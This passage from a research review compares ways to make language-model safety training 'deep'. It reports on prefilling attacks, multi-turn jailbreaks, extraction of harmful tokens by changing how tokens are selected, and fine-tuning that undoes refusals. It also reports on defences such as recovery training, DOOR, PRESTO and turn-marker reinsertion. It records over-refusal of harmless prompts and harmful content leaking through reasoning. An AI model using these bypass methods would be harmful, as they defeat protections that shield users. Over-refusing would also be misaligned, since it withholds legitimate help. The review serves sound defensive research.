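Qi and colleagues prefilled at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 their training covered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and used the first part of each as the start of another model's reply.

When a response began with 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT with recovery training refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore helped even this far into a response, but much less than it does near the start. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers can respond to deeper training with a longer opening.

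Further training can also undo the protection. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate on responses that began with 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Both results can hold, because a model may keep refusing direct requests while it loses the newer ability to stop a harmful response it has started.

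The refusal rates may be somewhat underestimated because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues looked for set refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, but they scored both versions of Gemma the same way.

### Supervised fine-tuning goes deeper than DPO

Recovery examples work with more than one kind of loss, and the choice of loss matters. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary ones. The original aligned models wrote the safe responses, a jailbroken copy wrote the harmful ones, and the researchers checked each pair by hand. The methods therefore shared the same style of refusal and differed in how they used the responses.

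Their own method, DOOR, combines supervised training on recovery examples with a loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives some refusal tokens more influence than others. The results were:

| Training | Prefilling success, Llama | Prefilling success, Gemma | Multi-turn attack success, Llama | Harmless XSTest prompts refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
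| None | 54.7% | 34.6% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Zhao and colleagues also compared training with and without recovery examples under the same loss. The examples made models far more resistant to prefilling, though DPO benefited less than supervised fine-tuning. None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. Recovery examples teach a model to interrupt a harmful reply, which helps little if the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful.

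They then measured how far each model had diverged from its starting model. Supervised training with recovery examples produced a larger divergence, spread more evenly over the response, while DPO mainly changed the first few tokens. Because they measured this on the training data, the results show where in the response training changed the model, but not how well the change carries over to new prompts.

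The DPO loss helps to explain the difference. Let $R_r$ be the refusal's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, which is the model that DPO starts from, and let $R_h$ be the same ratio for the harmful answer. DPO multiplies its gradient by the weight

$$w = \frac{R_h^\beta}{R_r^\beta + R_h^\beta}$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and $w$ is 0.5. If training makes the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged, $w$ falls to about 0.01 with $\beta = 0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used. The training signal is then almost gone, although the model is no more likely to refuse than before.

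A model can easily make a 100-token answer 10,000 times less likely. It can lower each token's probability by about 9%, or lower only the first token's probability by a factor of 10,000. The deep change reduces the DPO loss no more than the shallow one. Zhao and colleagues found that after a harmful opening, the DPO model was even less likely to refuse than the original model.

W-DOOR gives more weight to tokens that are much more likely under a DPO-trained model than under the original. In recovery examples, these include "cannot", which marks the turn from a harmful answer to a refusal. The method therefore puts more weight on stock refusal words, yet it had the lowest success rates for prefilling attacks in the table. This is evidence against the idea that stock wording prevents recovery, although the model also refused more harmless prompts than with DOOR.

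### The same pairs in a different order

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* keeps the standard DPO loss and the same preference pairs, but trains on the pairs from easy to hard. To score a pair's difficulty, the method has the untrained model answer the prompt, then compares how closely the answer resembles the safe response with how closely it resembles the unsafe one. Training has three stages, and harder examples join the pool gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

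Changing the reference model should counteract the fading DPO signal because it resets both ratios to 1 and the weight to 0.5, so the model can keep learning. The gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses did jump at the boundaries between stages.

The experiments used versions of three models with their safety training removed. These are the attack success rates after prefilling:

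| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| DPO with a growing pool | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| DPO in stages with new reference models | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Both | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

The combined method also suppressed unsafe tokens deep in the response more strongly than standard DPO did. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, which means the trained model typically gives an unsafe token there about one eight-thousandth of its original probability.

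All the methods used the same training responses, so differences in refusal wording can't explain the gains. The new schedule apparently makes better use of the harmful answers among DPO's rejected responses. Even so, between 15% and 29% of the prefilling attempts succeeded.

The work also found a more basic problem, which is that many pairs in safety data don't contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. An automatic judge rated 82.2% of the preferred responses in the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two responses. In HH-RLHF, it rated 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. Training on such pairs could teach a model the wrong lesson even if the refusals are varied, so the researchers removed them first.

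### A likely refusal can leave harm close behind

Vega and Singh (2026), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, argue that recovery training can look more successful than it is. After a harmful opening, a trained model may give a refusal a high probability while harmful continuations remain among its most likely alternatives. Someone who controls how the software picks tokens can then select one of them instead of the refusal. Vega and Singh showed that a generalised form of prefilling could extract harmful content from models with recovery training.

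When the refusals in the data have low entropy, as stock refusals do, training can reach a low loss while a harmful token remains the second most likely. Suppose that after a harmful opening a model gives the stock refusal token a probability of 0.02 and the most likely harmful token 0.60. Training raises the refusal token's score until its probability reaches 0.98. If the other scores stay the same, the harmful token's probability falls to 0.012, but it is now the second most likely token. The loss is only 0.02 and the gradient on the harmful token's score is 0.012, so further training barely changes that score.

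Varied wording would put more refusals ahead of the harmful token without teaching the model to avoid it. If the data used sixteen equally common openings, each would end up with a probability of about 0.061, and the harmful token would drop from second place to seventeenth, which is still near the top of a vocabulary with many thousands of tokens. Its probability would still be 0.012, and the gradient on its score would be no larger.

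This is probably the best theoretical case for varied wording as a defence against prefilling, and nobody appears to have tested it. Vega and Singh argue that training should match the ideal distribution's ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities. Their method, PRESTO, penalizes attention to the harmful prefilled tokens and doesn't depend on new refusals. A model that gave those tokens little attention would predict its next word more as it does at the start of a reply, where it usually refuses.

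Across three open-weight models, PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 under the new attack. StrongREJECT rates how useful a reply is to someone with a harmful aim. The relative gain is large, but the remaining harm depends on how high the score was before PRESTO.

### Deciding before answering

Another approach accepts that early tokens matter most and uses them to assess the request rather than apologize. Ma and colleagues train a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version of the method, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and it also writes a reply, so no judge has to read the response.

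On five sets of multi-turn attacks, this version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. With the instructions but no training, the averages were only 66.3% and 71.8%. False refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The decision is always one of two fixed labels, so it is as repetitive as any refusal opening. Yet when Ma and colleagues removed it from the format and kept the assessment, safety fell on every attack set, and on attacks written by people it fell below that of the undefended Llama. Removing the assessment did less damage. Fixed wording is evidently compatible with better safety when the model has to consider the request before it commits to a response.

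The response still has a critical point, which the method moves to the decision. Ma and colleagues could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting that decision. Someone who can write the start of a reply might therefore supply the decision too, although training also made replies somewhat safer after the decision was overwritten. The main comparison covers multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't show how well the defence works against ordinary prefilling.

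Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, give training more room to work with. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that safety training without deep reasoning leaves models open to requests that disguise their intent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, first fine-tune a model on reasoning that assesses a harmful request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses and suggests a safe alternative. They then use reinforcement learning with four rewards, which cover:

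- whether the reasoning assesses safety explicitly
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the two agree
- whether the answer offers constructive help

Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer false refusals than earlier methods on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the longer text creates a new risk, because a model can give harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. The method also changes the content, length and position of refusals all at once, so its success wouldn't show which of these matters.

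### Returning to the start of the turn

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses no new refusals. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues observe that a chat model makes its refusal decision at the markers that open its turn, and suggest that refusal training concentrates safety there through repetition. Their method reinserts these markers mid-response, which prompts the model to reconsider what it has written as if it were about to begin a reply.

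They tested two versions. In one, the software makes a temporary copy of the response at regular intervals, adds the markers to it and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations at the inserted markers to predict whether the response is harmful, without generating extra text.

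The following refusal rates are for Gemma-2-9B-IT after 500 harmful tokens:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Markers and a short continuation | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Markers and a classifier | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, which developers could still prefill, refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens. With the inserted markers and a short continuation, it refused more than 95% after 500 harmful tokens. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of Gemma's replies to XSTest prompts. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens.

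The success of the short continuation suggests that shallow safety training teaches the model more than its behaviour normally shows. The model can recognise the harmful text and refuse in its usual words once it returns to the position where it learned to do so. Varied wording would not obviously make this easier, and it could make refusals harder to detect because the detection software looks for set phrases.

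The classifier's results are weaker evidence about refusal training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained it on labelled harmful and harmless conversations, so it works more like a guard model that uses the chat model's activations. Its accuracy shows that those activations contain information about harmfulness, but not that the chat model would act on it. Both versions also require control of the software that runs the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch them off. Even when they are running, a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the response.

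### Rewarding safe content instead of refusal

OpenAI changed the target of training more fundamentally. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The new method judges the response. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1:

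$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

A detailed harmful answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may be completely safe, but with a helpfulness score of 0.1 it gets a reward of only 0.1. A reply that declines the dangerous part, explains why and offers a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6. This discourages stock refusals because they are unhelpful, but it does not directly reward variety.

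It also doesn't eliminate stock openings. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 begins its reply to a question about igniting fireworks with "Sorry—I can't help with", then gives general safety guidance and offers further help. The older model o3 answered the same question in full, but refused when the wording suggested bad intent.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The new model's unsafe replies also tended to be less severe. However, in automatic grading it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity.

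Young's theory gives a reason to expect deeper safety from this reward. After a stock refusal opening, training provides almost no signal about later tokens. But a general answer to a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses can still become harmful at any later point if the model adds operational detail. Those later choices affect the reward, so the model can learn from them.

The same argument predicts little improvement for requests that the model refuses from the first word. Both predictions are open because the paper's main experiments measure replies to ordinary requests and don't include prefilling or a divergence profile.
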